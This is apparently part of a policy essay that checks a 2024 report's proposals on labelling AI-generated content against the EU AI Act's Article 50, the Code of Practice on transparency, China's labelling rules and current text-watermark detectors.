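Text watermarks have since gone from prototypes to use in products, partly because of the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses the same principle as Aaronson's method. The company says the watermark has a negligible effect on speed, whereas the 2024 report lists heavy computing demands as a disadvantage of statistical watermarks. Anthropic confirms that detection is weak on short texts, factual passages and much computer code, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from its explanation how much text a checker would need.

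A detected watermark also does little to show where a text falls on the scale from raw to fully synthetic. If someone writes an article in German and has Claude translate it, the model chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), proofreading alone may also trigger detection, although Anthropic expects that light corrections will often leave too little to detect. The detector estimates whether Claude was involved, but it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

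The assessment's claim that detectors were often missing is better supported, if it means that the people who need them often can't use them. In an August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson complained that Google had restricted access to its text detector so much that it was of limited use to academics who wanted to check students' work. Anthropic planned to open its own detector more widely, but its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes access that is still limited. Those with access include selected businesses, which can check their own Claude output.

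## Her policy proposals and what law and practice have done since

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh ended their 2024 report with recommendations on how companies should disclose synthetic content and how governments should write and test the rules. The EU AI Act now addresses some of the same issues.

### From Article 52 to Article 50

The report was based on the version of the Act that negotiators had agreed on 2 February 2024. Article 52(1a) of that draft required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, and Article 52(3) required deployers to disclose deepfakes. A provider develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses one professionally. The final law has both duties in Article 50. Both were in the draft before the report came out, so their presence in the law is not evidence that she influenced it. No public comment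 from her on the final article or the rules that followed has been found.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December, so every duty in the table applies as of 6 December 2026. The table follows a summary by the European Commission.

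| Who | Duty | Applies since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of new generative systems | Add machine-readable marks to the output | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Add machine-readable marks to the output | 2 December 2026 |
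| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it | 2 August 2026 |

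A provider that breaks the marking duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Content made public before 2 August needs no mark or label, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

The longer delay affects Article 13, the other provision Molavi Vasse'i had planned to study at Mozilla. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. So a bank that buys a loan-scoring system cannot yet use Article 13 to get information about the system from the vendor.

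Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate.

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking and detection and 219 for the section on visible labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the marking and detection section. Midjourney and Stability AI, whose image generators the 2024 report mentions, were not on the list. Both companies must still obey Article 50, but authorities may ask non-signatories for more evidence of how they comply.

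### Making disclosure mandatory

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted disclosure to be compulsory because people who mean to deceive will not label their work voluntarily. This argument is weak on its own, since the same people can ignore a legal duty. The incentives of ordinary companies are a better reason for compulsion. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that providers often want to let customers make content with no sign that it is artificial. A company that marks its output could lose those customers to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to mark it.

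Their study also examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 38% (19) had adequate watermarking and 8% (4) had adequate labelling of deepfakes. The researchers read the Act as requiring the visible label to be in the image itself, not just elsewhere on the generator's website, so that it would stay with the picture when someone shared it. Article 50 did not yet apply, so the companies that fell short were not breaking the law. The percentages are a baseline and do not measure compliance in December 2026.

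A compulsory rule can still fail to cover people who run an AI model on their own computers. Article 50 covers free and open-source systems, but only finished ones, such as apps and web tools, not the models behind them. A developer can release a model that adds no marks and leave the duty to mark its output to whoever builds a product with it. The code encourages model developers to build in watermarking but does not require it.

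The two authors praised Article 35 of the Digital Services Act for making platforms act on deepfakes without prescribing a technique. It is a less convincing example of a mandate than they suggest, because it lists prominent markings among the measures a very large platform may use to reduce its risks, which leaves the platform some room to choose others.

### Machine-readable marks and public detectors

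The report prioritises standardised, tamper-resistant watermarks and unbiased, widely available detectors. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh argued that these would place less burden on users and make the rules easier to enforce.

But a mark that only software can read does not inform the person looking at the content. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The 2024 report lists the same drawback, and partly for this reason, its authors also wanted detectors and public education.

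For images, audio and video, the code generally requires signatories to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. If a platform strips the metadata, the watermark may survive. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, for texts longer than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones. The 200-token threshold is at the low end of the "few hundred" tokens that Aaronson's prototype needed.

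Signatories must provide a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get free access with no limit on requests. The general public must also have access to the detector if they may see the content.

Signatories may make an exception for text and restrict its watermark detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, because text watermarks can give misleading results. A student accused of handing in AI-written work might have to rely on the university to run the check. The restriction protects people from amateur accusations based on weak evidence, but also makes it harder for them to challenge a result.

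Another practical problem is that each company's detector looks for that company's marks. Fact-checkers have had to upload an image to one provider's system after another, according to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry. The law firm Freshfields describes two of the code's possible solutions: a publicly readable signpost in the content that directs software to the right detector, and a shared detector run by a group of signatories. Either would be a step towards the global detection standard that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh recommended.

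Their call for public education has had less effect on the code, which encourages signatories to provide teaching material but does not require it.

### Responsibility at the source and on platforms

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted the company whose system generates the content to have the main responsibility, and any separate platform that distributes it to share that responsibility. To show why responsibility should start where content is generated, their report describes fake explicit images of Taylor Swift that were viewed 47 million times on X before the platform suspended the account that posted them.

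Article 50 follows the first part of this proposal by requiring the provider to add the machine-readable mark. But it requires the deployer, not the platform, to add a visible label. Someone who makes a deepfake privately, for a joke or for revenge, is not a deployer, so the article does not require them to label it. The code encourages, but does not require, signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata marks. A platform could remove the metadata from a correctly marked image without breaking Article 50.

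Platforms cannot reliably recognise synthetic content that has no mark, which is a good reason not to make them label every synthetic post. To avoid fines, they might label authentic photographs as artificial. A narrower duty to keep existing marks and show them to users would avoid most of that problem.

The authors also asked regulators to respond quickly as companies such as OpenAI became platforms themselves. The omnibus now gives the Commission power to enforce the AI Act where an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one. Supervision starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

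China puts more of the duty on platforms. The 2024 report covered only China's 2023 interim measures, which required generative AI services to label images, videos and other output. Since 1 September 2025, the country's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required a label that people can see or hear as well as a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. These rules are closer than Article 50 to the shared responsibility that Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh proposed. But a provider may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, and must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

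### Protecting creators from tracking

These records can put people at risk. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite image-editing software that stores every step of a designer's work. This history helps show how artificial a picture is, but it also lets others monitor the designer and could expose political activists who have to work in secret. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted the law to stop technology companies from collecting more data than disclosure requires.

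Less tracking also leaves less evidence. A mark that records only that AI was used does not show whether someone removed a lamp post from an image or fabricated a riot, and it does little to help police find the maker of a sexual deepfake.

The code's compromise is to record what the software did but not who used it. It encourages signatories to name the AI system, the company and the type of edit, such as removing an object, and to combine several edits into one entry. Signatories should leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

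Signatories may log generated content to recognise it later, but they may log only the output, and users must have control over what the company stores and for how long. The code states that this creates no general commitment to keep people's prompts. A company that runs a detector must also delete submitted files as soon as the check ends. On this recommendation, the code is close to what the two authors wanted, at least for the companies that sign it.

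### "Slow AI"

The authors use "slow AI" to mean technology that companies develop with social responsibility in mind and release only after dealing with the harm it could do. They suggested, for example, that a company test its labels and detectors before launching a generator, and they wanted more research funding for this approach.

Testing takes time and money, and a company that waits may lose its market to a competitor that doesn't. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus mostly gave the EU more time without fixing these problems. Her criticism would apply more strongly to a rule that made every AI system wait for proof of safety, though it is not aimed at watermarks.

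The Act has a limited version of the idea. Under the European Commission's guidance, providers must meet their Article 50 duties before they put a system on the market. The standard for testing the marks is less settled. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories to the code may rely on documented internal tests, which authorities can review. The four-month grace period let existing generators continue without marks, which reversed the order the authors proposed.

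A new ban on some sexual deepfake systems comes closer. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not release a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this. The same applies to child sexual abuse material. Possible safeguards in the omnibus include filters, cleaned training data and training models to refuse such requests. The ban also addresses Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's criticism that labels come too late for the victim.

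### Citizens in regulatory sandboxes

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh contrasted engineers, who release a product, find its faults and revise it, with legislators, who are expected to get a law on the same technology right from the start. A law that doesn't work can block better approaches for years. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting for testing, usually of a company's new product. They proposed using sandboxes to test the rules as well, with citizens and communities taking part. For instance, a group of ordinary users might try out several deepfake labels before a legislature chose one.

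The report does not explain who would choose the citizens or what would happen if they and the regulator disagreed. A small trial would also miss fraudsters, who matter most to a disclosure rule, because they would not volunteer. The trial could still test whether people notice and understand a label, which is much better to learn before a law takes effect.

The Act's sandboxes do not give citizens this role. They are meant to help companies develop and test AI systems before release, under a plan that the company and the authority agree on, and citizens have no part in deciding what to test. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Smaller companies get priority in the EU-level sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may set up. The Act also lists regulatory learning among the sandboxes' aims, so authorities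 can use the results to suggest changes to the law.

The code was drafted more openly, through consultation. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments took part, according to the European Commission, which plans to review the code at least every two years. That schedule resembles the regular updating the authors wanted. However, the participants were mostly organisations and experts, and they commented on drafts but did not test the rules on the public.

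### Using technology to enforce the rules

Governments use software to enforce rules against individuals in policing, border control and the filtering of uploads. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh argued that governments seldom use it to protect people from companies, apart from a few consumer rights tools and programs that block online tracking. They suggested that legal technology could check whether companies disclose AI-generated content.

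Scanning the internet for unmarked content would not work well as a way to find generators that break the law. A picture with no detectable watermark may come from such a generator, but it may also be an ordinary photograph or a marked image that someone has altered, so automated accusations would often be wrong.

A regulator or campaign group can avoid this by making an image with a known system and checking it for a mark. If there is none, they can ask the provider to explain why. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, so others can use it for such checks. The free detectors that the code requires could also let outsiders check for marks they cannot read on their own. The omnibus also lets the AI Office order companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, which would help it find out why a mark was missing.
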